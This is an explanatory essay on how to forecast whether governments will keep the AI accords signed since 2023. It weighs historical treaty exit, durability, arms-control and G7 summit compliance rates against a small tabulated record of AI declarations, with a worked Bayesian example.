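# How much weight to give the record of AI accords against historical treaty base rates

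## The forecasting problem and the ideas it rests on

Since 2023, governments have signed roughly a dozen international accords on artificial intelligence (AI). An accord here means any agreement or joint declaration between governments, legally binding or not. People who plan around these accords need some idea of how likely the signatories are to do what they promised. A forecaster can estimate this from the long record of agreements in fields such as arms control and the environment and from the short record of the AI accords themselves, but it is hard to decide how much weight to give each.

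On 9 November 2026, the leaders of nine countries, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a statement on AI safety with the heads of nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands titles the text *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée, the French president's office, titles it *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations (tests of what an AI model can do and how it can go wrong) and to create a "publicly accessible shared repository". The text sets no deadline, so a forecaster has to choose one before estimating the chance that they will do so.

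States probably honour their treaties at a high rate, but that rate may be a misleading basis for forecasting compliance with the Paris text, which is not a treaty. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, notes that discussions of the subject customarily begin with the legal scholar Louis Henkin's remark that nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally good but trace much of it to selection, since states choose what goes into their treaties and often choose obligations that require little of them. A rate based on easy promises is a poor guide to whether states will keep a hard one. Data from other fields also cannot reveal anything peculiar to AI.

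The opposite approach is to count only the AI accords. They are the most similar cases, but there are only about a dozen, and nobody has observed any of them for much more than three years. With twelve cases, a single accord that moves from success to failure lowers the success rate by about eight percentage points. Some of the promises have also been neither fulfilled nor broken yet, so whoever does the counting has to decide how to classify them.

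So neither record will do alone. Combining them takes a few ideas from statistics and a few from international law.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, gives a medical example. When a patient looks pale and may be in trouble, a good diagnosis starts with how often patients of similar age, history and symptoms suffer the feared event. The details of the individual case are then reasons to adjust that rate up or down.

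Any case belongs to many reference classes, and the choice among them can matter more than anything the forecaster does later. War, Rao's own subject, is an example. Across all pairs of countries in a given year, the base rate of war is close to zero, because most pairs have nothing to fight about. Among international crises since 1945, meaning disputes in which leaders saw a serious threat, had little time and faced a real possibility of fighting, 17% reached full-scale war. Within that group, crises that opened with violence escalated to serious clashes or war about 61% of the time, compared with about 19% for those that opened with a non-violent military move such as a mobilisation.

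An analyst watching troops gather on a border should clearly take the base rate from the crises rather than from the full list of country pairs. The choice is less clear for the Paris repository, which an analyst could compare with all international agreements, with non-binding declarations, with promises to set up shared scientific facilities, or with AI accords only. Each narrower group contains cases more like the repository, but fewer of them.

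### Treaties, declarations and ratification

Legal form is the most obvious way to sort the cases. A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that is binding under international law. Article 26 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* requires the parties to a treaty in force to perform it in good faith. A declaration is usually not binding. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" deliberately to signal that they intend to state aspirations rather than create obligations.

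Whether an agreement is a treaty depends on whether the parties intended to bind themselves, not on its title, though according to the guide that intention can be hard to establish. The 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, while the 1992 Rio Declaration is a statement of aspirations. For most AI accords, the intention is clear. At the New Delhi summit of February 2026, for example, representatives of more than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed principles that CADE (2026), in *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, describes as voluntary.

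Signing a treaty is also different from joining it. Many treaties require ratification, the later step by which a state formally consents to its obligations, usually after its parliament has approved. Until then, a signatory's only duty is to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The treaty enters into force only when its conditions are met, commonly a fixed number of ratifications.

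The gap between signing a treaty and ratifying it can be wide. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened for signature a convention on AI that it calls the first legally binding international treaty of its kind (Council of Europe, 2026). Ten parties signed on 5 September, and eleven more had signed by June 2026. But as of October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed only one ratification, by the European Union, and no date of entry into force.

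This matters for the choice of reference class. A dataset of treaties in force leaves out every agreement that stalled between signature and ratification, and the ones that stalled were presumably the ones governments cared less about. AI declarations pass through no such filter. They enter the count on the day of signature, the half-hearted along with the serious. Someone who takes a compliance rate from ratified treaties and applies it to freshly signed declarations will therefore tend to be too optimistic, even if governments take AI exactly as seriously as anything else. (There is a consideration on the other side: a declaration needs no parliament's approval, so work on its promises can start at once.)

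### What counts as keeping the promise

"Will they keep it?" can mean at least four things, and the answers can differ for the same accord.

| Outcome | Meaning | The question for the Paris promise |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | A promised, checkable item (a report, an institution, a rule) comes into being | Is the repository online? |
| Compliance | A party's conduct matches what the accord asks of it | Does each signatory publish its non-sensitive findings? |
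| Effect | The accord makes a difference compared with its absence | Do signatories publish more than they would have done anyway? |
| Exit | A party formally withdraws from the accord or openly repudiates it | Has any signatory disowned the declaration? |

Delivery is the easiest to check. It is close to part of what Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, calls implementation, which means putting a commitment into practice by passing laws or creating institutions. For example, ten members established an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI in November 2024, according to a UK government press release. Checking that the network exists is simple, but its existence doesn't show that it does anything useful. Similarly, a repository could go online and stay nearly empty.

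Judging compliance requires a standard to compare conduct against. Meyer points out that even a promise to cut emissions by a stated percentage requires agreement on how to measure them. The Paris text is much looser. Its signatories commit to sharing "non-sensitive" findings with the public, but the text doesn't define the word. A government that published very little could say that the rest was sensitive, and two careful people might disagree about whether it had complied.

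Most people ultimately care about an agreement's effect, and compliance is an unreliable sign of it. Meyer treats the two as separate scales, so a rule can be high on one and low on the other. Russia's commitment under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, combined high compliance with low effect. The protocol measured emissions against 1990, before the Soviet economy collapsed, and by the time Russia ratified, its emissions had already fallen steeply for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Raustiala cites the whaling treaties, whose quotas for most of their history roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance looked nearly perfect, though he adds that evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. Meyer suggests that human rights treaties may show the reverse, pushing governments to improve while many of them still fall short of the standard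 at any given moment.

A forecaster asking only about compliance can count coincidental compliance as a success without asking what caused it. But Raustiala warns against judging from a snapshot, because conduct that matches a rule by accident can stop matching it when circumstances change. Estimating an accord's effect requires knowing what governments would have done without it, which nobody observes.

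Exit is rarer and more visible. Treaty registers record it. The Dutch Treaty Database, for example, has columns for renunciation and termination, both empty for the AI convention. A declaration such as the Paris one has no withdrawal procedure, so a government could leave only by publicly repudiating it. A government that has lost interest has little reason to do that when it can do nothing. A low exit rate among declarations is therefore weak evidence that governments are keeping them.

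A base rate for one of these outcomes cannot be used to forecast another. For example, the fact that few states leave treaties does not show that the Paris repository will probably appear.

### Updating a proportion

Once the outcome is fixed, Bayes' rule is a standard way to combine an old record with a new one. The forecaster starts with a prior, the probabilities held before seeing the new data, and ends with a posterior, the probabilities held afterwards. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is how probable the new data would be under each possible state of the world.

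The unknown is p, the share of accords of a given kind whose signatories deliver what they promised. Suppose the historical record suggests that p is about 60%, without much certainty. A convenient way to represent this estimate and its uncertainty is a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height at p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(6,4) therefore has a mean of 60%, and it carries the weight of ten earlier observations, six successes and four failures.

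Now suppose that 9 of 12 AI accords, or 75%, succeed. If the accords are independent, the likelihood of that result is proportional to p⁹(1 − p)³. The prior was proportional to p⁵(1 − p)³. Multiplying the two gives p¹⁴(1 − p)⁶, the curve for Beta(15,7). This is the same as adding the 9 new successes to the prior's 6 and the 3 new failures to its 4. The posterior mean is 15/22, about 68%, which is also the probability that the next accord of the same kind will succeed.

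The same number is a weighted average of the two rates. The historical 60% counts as ten of the twenty-two observations, so it gets a weight of 10/22. The AI accords supply the other twelve, so their 75% gets 12/22, which puts the result slightly closer to 75%.

The prior put p between about 30% and 86% with 95% probability, and the posterior narrows that range to between 48% and 85%. A forecaster who ignored history and started from a flat prior, on which every rate is equally likely, would get a posterior mean of 71% and a range from 46% to 91%. The historical record therefore adds some precision, but not much, and only if it is right to count it as ten observations.

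The 60% and the 9 of 12 are illustrative figures, not measurements. Later calculations reuse them so that the size of each correction is easy to see.

### Four difficulties and an order of work

The calculation leaves out most of what makes the problem hard. It counts the historical record as ten observations, which is an arbitrary choice. The same 60% historical rate would have given a posterior of 73% if counted as two observations and 62% if counted as a hundred. The AI accords are also young, so an accord with a clean record today may still lose a party or miss its promise in year six. Many of the same governments have signed several accords (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to the evaluation network and also signed in Paris), so one change of policy could break several promises at once, and twelve accords carry less information than twelve independent ones would. Finally,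 AI accords may differ so much from arms control or environmental agreements that the historical rate is the wrong place to start.

The order of these steps is partly forced. The first is to define the outcome and find a historical rate for it, since otherwise there is no way to know what to count among the AI accords. The next is to tabulate those accords under the same definition. Pooling the two records then requires a defensible figure in place of the arbitrary ten. The corrections for short observation and shared signatories follow, because both change how much weight the AI record deserves. Whether AI accords form a class of their own is best considered after those corrections, when the gap between the two records no longer includes differences that time and overlapping membership could explain. A forecast for something like the Paris repository is worth making only after all these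 steps.

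## Choosing an outcome and a historical rate for it

The base rate for treaties depends on the outcome and the type of agreement being counted. States that ratified multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 later withdrew unilaterally less than 1% of the time. A typical US executive agreement, which is made without the Senate's two-thirds vote, had about a 40% chance of ending within thirty years. The G7 governments fell short of full compliance in about a third of the cases that researchers checked after the 2025 summit, and about half of Europe's conventional arms control agreements since 1918 were not clear successes. All four figures measure how often international commitments ended or disappointed in some sense, but the largest is more than sixty times the smallest.

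Choosing a single outcome narrows the range of historical rates, but the rate still depends on the period, the unit and the denominator, as the two main counts of treaty exits show.

### Exit

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt compiled the ratifications and withdrawals that the United Nations Treaty Series records for multilateral treaties. From 1945 through 2010, states deposited 74,255 instruments of ratification to 2,579 treaties and exited unilaterally 572 times. That is 0.77%, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications. An exit is unilateral if one state leaves while the other parties remain bound, so a joint decision to end a treaty, as with the Warsaw Pact in 1991, doesn't count.

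Helfer's earlier count, in *Exiting Treaties* (2005), found 1,547 denunciations and withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. That rate, 4.8%, is six times Schmidt's for nearly the same decades. Helfer counted 2.7 times as many exits as Schmidt and fewer than half as many ratifications.

Different definitions probably explain part of the difference in exit counts. Helfer's total includes what he calls "housekeeping" denunciations, in which a foreign ministry withdraws from treaties that no longer have any effect. It also includes replacements. In the International Labour Organization, for example, ratifying a revised convention can automatically denounce the old one, even though the state has only replaced a convention with its update. The denominators are harder to reconcile, since Schmidt counts more ratifications across fewer treaties. Schmidt's narrower definition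 is the better starting point for most questions about AI accords, where "exit" means that a government has changed its mind.

Counting treaties rather than individual memberships changes the rate again. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, Helfer found that 191, or 3.5%, had lost at least one party by the end of 2004. Among treaties from 1945 to 1949, the share was 37 of 265, or 14%, presumably in part because they had been around longest. Schmidt counts 222 initial exits, which would be 8.6% of the treaties in that dataset if each one came from a different treaty. The other 350 exits followed an earlier departure, so exits tend to cluster. In Schmidt's data, the rate at which treaties lose any party is about ten times the rate at which a particular party, such as France, leaves.

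Forecasters are usually asked about withdrawal after a government has threatened to leave. For that situation the best evidence comes from international organisations, meaning treaty-based bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year, in data covering 198 countries and 534 organisations. The paper doesn't give the total number of memberships, so the count can't be converted into a percentage, but it amounts to less than one withdrawal per organisation in over a century. The paper also reports that about 90% of threats to leave are never carried out. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and then rescinded the threat.

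A credible threat might therefore raise the chance of exit from under 1% to around 10%, but the state would still probably stay. Exit is also often temporary, since about half of the states that leave an organisation later return to it.

None of these rates covers declarations. Schmidt excludes informal agreements because outsiders can't observe when a state enters or leaves one, and because entering and leaving are poorly defined. A government is unlikely to repudiate the Paris declaration formally, mainly because ignoring it is easier.

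### Durability

A treaty can also end altogether. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, by Nyarko, followed 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012, using the State Department's list of treaties in force. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. About 20% did, after an average of 7.3 years.

The data allow an unusually clean comparison between two ways of making the same legal commitment. About 5% of the agreements were treaties in the American sense, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The rest were executive agreements, which the president concludes with the approval of a simple majority in both houses of Congress, under authority Congress gave in advance, or alone. Both kinds bind the United States in the same way under international law.

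A plain percentage would mislead here, because an agreement signed in 2011 had hardly any time to end by 2012. Nyarko instead estimated the hazard, the chance per year that an agreement still in force will end. The model is

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βxᵢ)

where h₀(t) is the hazard of an executive agreement at age t, and xᵢ is 1 for a treaty and 0 otherwise. (The full version adds terms for the president, the subject and the partner country.) A negative β means that treaties last longer. Nyarko estimated β separately for agreements made when the president was weak in the Senate and when the president was strong, and got −1.315 and −1.171. Since exp(−1.315) is 0.27 and exp(−1.171) is 0.31, a treaty of any given age was only about 30% as likely to end that year as a comparable executive agreement.

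For a typical agreement, Nyarko puts the chance of ending within the whole period at 0.15 for a treaty and 0.5 for an executive agreement. Those numbers look like cumulative hazards, which are yearly hazards added together. A cumulative hazard H corresponds to a probability of 1 − exp(−H), so they convert to 14% and 39%, which match the 0.14 and 0.4 that Nyarko reports from the survival curves. The converted figures are the ones to use. "Typical" here means only a defence agreement with Mexico that President Reagan signed, because those were the most common values in the data.

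Across all the agreements, the roughly 1,600 endings in 129,518 yearly observations give a crude hazard of about 1.2% a year.

Agreements can end because they expire on schedule, finish their work or are replaced, and the State Department's list doesn't distinguish these endings from failures. Also, 94% of Nyarko's cases are bilateral, while most AI accords have many signatories. The gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements is probably the finding that applies best to AI accords. Nyarko's explanation is that a president who works to win two-thirds of the Senate must care about the agreement. The difference between −1.315 and −1.171 is consistent with this, since treaties had the larger advantage when Senate consent was harder to get, though Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. If this explanation is right, commitments that take little effort to make are less durable,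 and an AI declaration takes even less effort than an executive agreement.

### Arms control

People often compare AI accords with arms control, but there doesn't seem to be a single compliance rate for arms control as a whole. There is a good reason for that, and there are usable figures for several related outcomes.

Nobody checks whether states comply with many arms control agreements. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. At the top level, an independent body can verify what states report. At the next, states report on themselves without verification, and below that they can only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight at all. States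 concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, which capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Violations of an unmonitored agreement may never appear in any dataset. Any compliance rate for arms control will therefore mostly describe agreements that states cared enough about to monitor, and AI declarations mostly don't resemble those.

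The monitored treaties do provide a long series of accusations. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, reviews 35 years of American findings about Soviet and Russian conduct and describes how closely the violations followed the general security environment. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* describes a recent deterioration in Russian compliance. Yet in 2020, while the American government was accusing Russia of breaking other treaties, its compliance report found both countries in full compliance with New START, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out. This difference between treaties is a reason not to give each country a fixed reliability score. The American findings don't provide a historical rate either, because they are one rival's judgements about a handful of treaties.

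Andrew Reddie's dissertation, *Governing Insecurity*, assembles a dataset for testing how the design of arms control agreements affects compliance. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, reports Reddie's finding that agreements with no verification and agreements with the most stringent inspections are both at substantial risk of non-compliance. Stringent inspections may accompany non-compliance because states insist on them where they trust each other least, and because inspectors find violations.

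Budlong mainly studies how long agreements last, and verification looks quite different by that measure. Of 48 arms control agreements proposed since 1945, 29 (60%) entered into force. Seventeen of those 29 had no verification, and lacking it was associated with lasting longer. Two voluntary arrangements for controlling nuclear exports, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had lasted 47 and 46 years without verification. Budlong cautions that the method can't show that leaving out verification makes agreements last, and several of the short-lived agreements were simply recent. An accord can evidently persist for decades without anyone knowing how well its members keep it, so its survival is poor evidence of compliance.

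Sixty per cent is also the best available figure for whether a negotiated agreement takes effect at all. For individual signatories, *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) found that 28% had not ratified the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 27% the Outer Space Treaty and 25% the Arms Trade Treaty. These shares fall as latecomers ratify. More recent United Nations figures, which the paper also cites, show that 21 of 95 signatories (22%) have yet to ratify the nuclear weapons ban and 25 of 143 (17%) the Arms Trade Treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention looks far worse, with one ratification among 21 signatories, but it opened for signature only in 2024, whereas the Outer Space Treaty opened in 1967.

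Andersson Sundén and colleagues also tested whether a treaty's design predicts the gap. They found no significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, whether the treaty had dispute procedures, or whether it was bilateral or multilateral. Drawing on earlier research and individual cases, they suspect that domestic politics explains the gap instead. A forecaster who wants to know whether Japan will ratify the AI convention should probably spend more time studying the Japanese parliament than the convention's text.

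The closest figure to an overall success rate comes from Lippert's *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (2025), which covers 37 agreements since 1918 that limited non-nuclear forces. Lippert rated 18 as successes (49%), 4 as moderate successes and 10 as failures, while changed circumstances made the other 5 obsolete. Twelve of the 37 are still in effect.

The historical success rate depends heavily on the period chosen. Of the 18 agreements dated between 1919 and 1940, six succeeded and nine failed. Of the 19 later agreements, 12 succeeded and one failed, the Minsk agreement of 2015 on eastern Ukraine. The success rate is therefore 33% for the interwar period, 63% for the time since the Second World War and 49% for the whole century, and the choice among them depends on which period the forecaster thinks the coming years will resemble. The outcomes are also one scholar's judgements,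 and some readers will find them generous (the 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia counts as a success). Success here is broader than compliance, since it depends partly on whether the agreement served its purpose.

### Environmental agreements

Scholars have catalogued many environmental agreements, but they have mostly recorded membership and design, which limits the use of these catalogues as a source of base rates for compliance. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, coded the exit clauses of 619 agreements from the International Environmental Agreements Database. About 34% require exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter require less, only about 2% require more, and about 36% set no notice period. These figures help in judging how quickly a party could leave, but they don't show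 how many parties keep their promises.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances is the usual example of an environmental treaty that states have kept. It is famous because it went well, so a historical rate should also include obscure and disappointing treaties.

Exit and compliance are also hard to treat as separate records. In 2011 Canada became the first country to give notice that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. A state that expects to miss a target can leave before anyone declares it in breach, and it then drops out of the group whose compliance is under review. A high compliance rate among the remaining parties is partly the result of such departures. Hardly anyone leaves a declaration, so declarations don't have this problem in the same form, but usually nobody tracks whether signatories comply with them, which is a worse problem.

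### Summit promises

The main exception is the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Union), whose leaders issue long lists of non-binding commitments every year. Since 1996, the G7 Research Group, a network based at the University of Toronto, has published annual reports on whether members keep these commitments.

The latest report, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), covers 20 of the 148 commitments that G7 leaders made in June 2025. Analysts score each member on each commitment, using public information about what it did between 18 June 2025 and 1 June 2026. A score of +1 means full compliance, 0 means partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 means the member did nothing or acted against the commitment. To turn an average score into a percentage, they add one and divide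 by two, so +1 becomes 100%, 0 becomes 50% and −1 becomes 0%.

The average for 2025 was +0.61, or 80%. For the four summits before that, it was between 90% and 96%. These percentages are higher than the share of promises kept, because every partial effort adds half a point. The individual scores allow a stricter count. Eight members and 20 commitments make 160 scores, which divide as follows.

| Score | Number of the 160 | Share |
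|---|---|---|
| Full compliance (+1) | 106 | 66% |
| Partial compliance or work in progress (0) | 45 | 28% |
| No compliance (−1) | 9 | 6% |

The same evidence supports a rate of 66% if only full compliance counts, 80% on the group's own scale, and 94% if any relevant effort is enough. All eight members complied fully with only four of the 20 commitments, so the rate is 20% if every member must keep the promise. The rate to use depends on how the AI forecast will be resolved.

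Even the 66% is probably too high for many AI promises. The four commitments with perfect scores concerned supporting biodiversity, promoting investment in quantum technology, improving border management and continuing to work with developing countries on infrastructure. A large government would normally do something that fits those descriptions within a year, even without trying to. The analysts score each member's actions, which can be real and still achieve little. They also chose the 20 commitments as priorities rather than at random, and a government may well work harder on its priorities than on the other 128.

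The lowest score went to the leaders' promise to develop a specific product, a roadmap for "standards-based" markets in critical minerals, with criteria for a minimum threshold. Five members got the middle score, three got −1 and none got full marks, for an average of 31%. This is only one commitment out of 20, and it may have failed for reasons peculiar to minerals. But it is the commitment that most resembles a promise to build a shared AI repository, and it scored much lower than the promises to support and promote things.

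### Are high rates a sign of shallow promises?

The pattern in the G7 scores is an instance of the selection problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised about treaties. Their argument depends on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement is easy to keep. The deeper an agreement is, the more each party gains by cheating while the others cooperate, so a deep agreement needs a credible threat of punishment. States know this and mostly sign agreements that they can keep without such a threat.

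They were arguing against a more optimistic view that Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had set out three years earlier in *On Compliance* (1993). Chayes and Chayes held that states generally intend to keep the treaties they make. When states fall short, the usual causes are unclear wording, a lack of money or administrative capacity, and the time it takes to change how a country behaves. If so, the remedy is to clarify the rules and help states that struggle to comply, and sanctions are mostly irrelevant.

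The two accounts are hard to distinguish using compliance data, because both predict that states will keep easy promises. They differ about a promise that is demanding, clearly worded and within the signatories' capacity, but that nobody can enforce. Chayes and Chayes would expect most states to keep it, while Downs and colleagues would expect many to break it. Such promises are rare, as the second account predicts, but this may also be because negotiators find it hard to agree on clear and demanding text.

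Some evidence about joining and leaving is indirectly relevant to the dispute. Peacock and colleagues cite earlier research finding that states are less likely to commit to environmental agreements with harder legal obligations, which is consistent with selection. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, and in the arms control data more demanding verification was associated with a slightly smaller ratification gap. Selection could also explain these results if the states that dislike strict rules never join. On balance, the objection looks strong enough that nobody should apply a compliance rate from easy promises to hard ones.

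If governments choose their AI promises the way they choose other summit promises, mostly picking things they were going to do anyway, the historical rate already includes the effect of that choice and will still predict compliance well. It becomes less reliable when the new promise is deeper than the old ones, which can be checked by asking what each signatory would have to change. Publishing evaluation findings that a signatory has itself judged non-sensitive requires very little change. A promise to delay releasing a model until foreign governments had tested it would require a great deal, so the G7 average would be a bad guide to compliance with it.

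Depth matters even more for forecasts of effect, since an agreement that requires no change can't have much effect. The broadest evidence is a synthesis by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They gathered 224 studies that tried to measure treaties' effects and ran a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, on the 82 of higher quality. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties in other fields, including human rights, the environment and security, mostly did not, and enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties more effective.

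This finding describes averages across fields and doesn't give the probability that any given accord will work. The synthesis includes a treaty only if researchers found a way to compare members with non-members, or the same states before and after the treaty. That is difficult for an agreement that nearly every state joins or that tries to prevent rare events, and a weak comparison can miss a real effect. Still, the result should lower expectations for AI accords, most of which have no enforcement and don't regulate trade.

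### Matching the forecast to a rate

The table pairs the questions that people ask about AI accords with the closest historical figure for each.

| Forecast about an AI accord | Historical rate to start from | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| A given party will formally leave a binding treaty | 0.77% of ratifications, 1945–2010 (Schmidt) | A share of all ratifications, with no fixed time limit |
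| At least one party will leave | 3.5% of treaties concluded after 1945, and 14% of the oldest (Helfer) | Rises with age and includes housekeeping |
| A party that threatens to leave will do so | About 10% of threats (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas) | Comes from formal organisations |
| The accord will end within about thirty years | 14% for US treaties, 39% for executive agreements (Nyarko) | Mostly bilateral, and an ending need not be a failure |
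| A negotiated treaty will enter into force | 60% of 48 arms control agreements (Budlong) | Small sample, limited to arms control |
| A binding limit on military AI will succeed | 49% of 37 European agreements, or 63% of the later ones (Lippert) | Success is one scholar's judgement |
| A government will act on a declaration | 66% fully, 94% at least partly, in 2025–26 (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen) | Lenient scoring of selected promises |
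| All the signatories will comply fully | 20% of 20 commitments (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen) | Eight members, while AI accords can have dozens |
| The accord will have its intended effect | No usable percentage, but low outside trade and finance (Hoffman and colleagues) | Few accords allow a good comparison |

Summit promises are usually a better comparison than arms control treaties for the AI declarations that governments have been signing. Like most of those declarations, summit promises are non-binding texts that leaders or ministers adopt at a meeting, without ratification. Many of the same governments make both. The G7 Research Group looks at what governments did in the year after a summit, which is close to the horizon of many AI forecasts, whereas arms control outcomes took decades to emerge. The security motives for complying with an arms treaty, such as the fear that a rival is secretly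 building weapons, also mostly don't apply to a promise to publish test results. Arms control is the more popular analogy for AI, and it may be the right one for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

The G7 rates are probably too high for accords as large as the New Delhi principles on AI, which more than 90 countries and organisations endorsed. The G7 is a small group that meets every year, so a leader who ignored last year's promises has to face the same colleagues. Few of the New Delhi endorsers can expect anyone to ask what they have done since.

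The G7 scores are also a poor match for joint products, because they measure what each member did, while a shared repository either exists or doesn't. One government could build it while the others did nothing. All the signatories could also make a sincere start and have nothing online by the deadline, which would earn each of them 50% under the G7 method. The minerals roadmap is the only close precedent among the 20 commitments, and one case is too few to calculate a rate. A forecaster asking whether the Paris repository will appear on time has to start from the 66% for full compliance and lower it by judgement.

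## Tabulating the AI accords of 2023 to 2026

The United Nations registers treaties but not declarations, so anyone counting AI accords has to decide which agreements to include. Depending on the rule used, the count from February 2023 to December 2026 is between 6 and 20. A set of 20 accords would deserve much more weight against the historical record than a set of 6.

### Which texts count

A rule has to settle who must sign, what the text must be about, and whether follow-up texts are accords in their own right.

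The sensible minimum is two government signatories. This excludes the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and the promises AI companies made to the White House starting in 2023. It includes the Paris Declaration of November 2026 because nine governments made their own promises in it, although half of its signatories are companies.

The requirement that AI be the main subject is harder to apply to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI. Diplomats signed its founding text on 12 December 2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions reliable supply chains before AI and soon moves on to energy and critical minerals. In November 2026 ten governments signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations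 of Enduring Prosperity. Its full title, as given in Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), does not mention AI. But the Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) presents it as an AI agreement, and without AI the initiative would hardly exist. Including Pax Silica seems right, though there is a case for leaving it out.

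Follow-up texts make the biggest difference to the count. Counting every text gives 20:

- four from the G7, namely the Hiroshima Process of 2023, a 2024 action plan on AI at work, a leaders' statement on AI and prosperity in June 2025, and an energy work plan that October
- five from the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, including two from Seoul, where leaders and ministers each issued one
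- four on military AI, of which one is an American declaration and three come from the conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)
- three from Pax Silica, including a June 2026 statement on AI opportunity with 35 signatories, as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports
- four that belong to no series

| Rule | Accords |
|---|---|
| Every text counts | 20 |
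| Each series counts once, except that the AI summits count separately | 12 |
| Each series counts once | 9 |
| As above, without Pax Silica, texts that companies also signed, or texts whose signatories are unconfirmed | 6 |
| Legally binding agreements only | 2 |

The 12 are the most useful working list. The AI summits changed host, agenda and membership each time, moving from the safety of advanced models at Bletchley to inclusion and sustainability in Paris, so treating them as one accord would hide major differences. Counting REAIM as one accord is slightly inconsistent, because its signatories also changed between conferences. But its three texts elaborate a single agenda, and splitting them would add rows but little information.

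One of the 12 isn't ready to code, which leaves 11. The Paris Declaration cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (frontier models are the most capable ones) next to a United Nations Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026. The citation doesn't establish which governments signed the Call, if any, or what they promised. The totals of 20, 12 and 9 include the Call provisionally, but it shouldn't get a row until someone has taken both facts from its text.

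### The eleven accords

Accords are usually marked as delivered, partly delivered, not delivered or not yet due. A table of AI accords also needs a "no verdict" status for texts that contain no promise whose outcome an outsider could check.

| Accord | Date | Signatories | Binding | Promise to check | Deadline | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima Process | May 2023 | 7 countries and the EU | No | Set up a process for discussing generative AI | End of 2023 | Delivered |
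| US declaration on military AI | 2023 | More than 50 countries | No | Review, test and supervise military AI | None | No verdict |
| REAIM texts | February 2023, September 2024, February 2026 | About 60 countries for the first two, 35 for the third | No | Principles for responsible military use | None | No verdict |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No | Meet again | 2024 | Delivered |
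| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Build a network of AI safety institutes | None | Delivered |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | 20 countries and the EU | Yes | Enter into force | None | Not yet due |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | A platform for public-interest AI | Already launched | No verdict |
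| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | More than 90 countries and organisations | No | Voluntary principles | None | No verdict |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | July 2026 | 29 countries | Yes | Open an organisation in Shanghai | None reported | Not yet due |
| Paris Declaration | November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | No | A public repository of evaluation findings | None | Not yet due |
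| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 countries | No | Five working groups | None reported | Not yet due |

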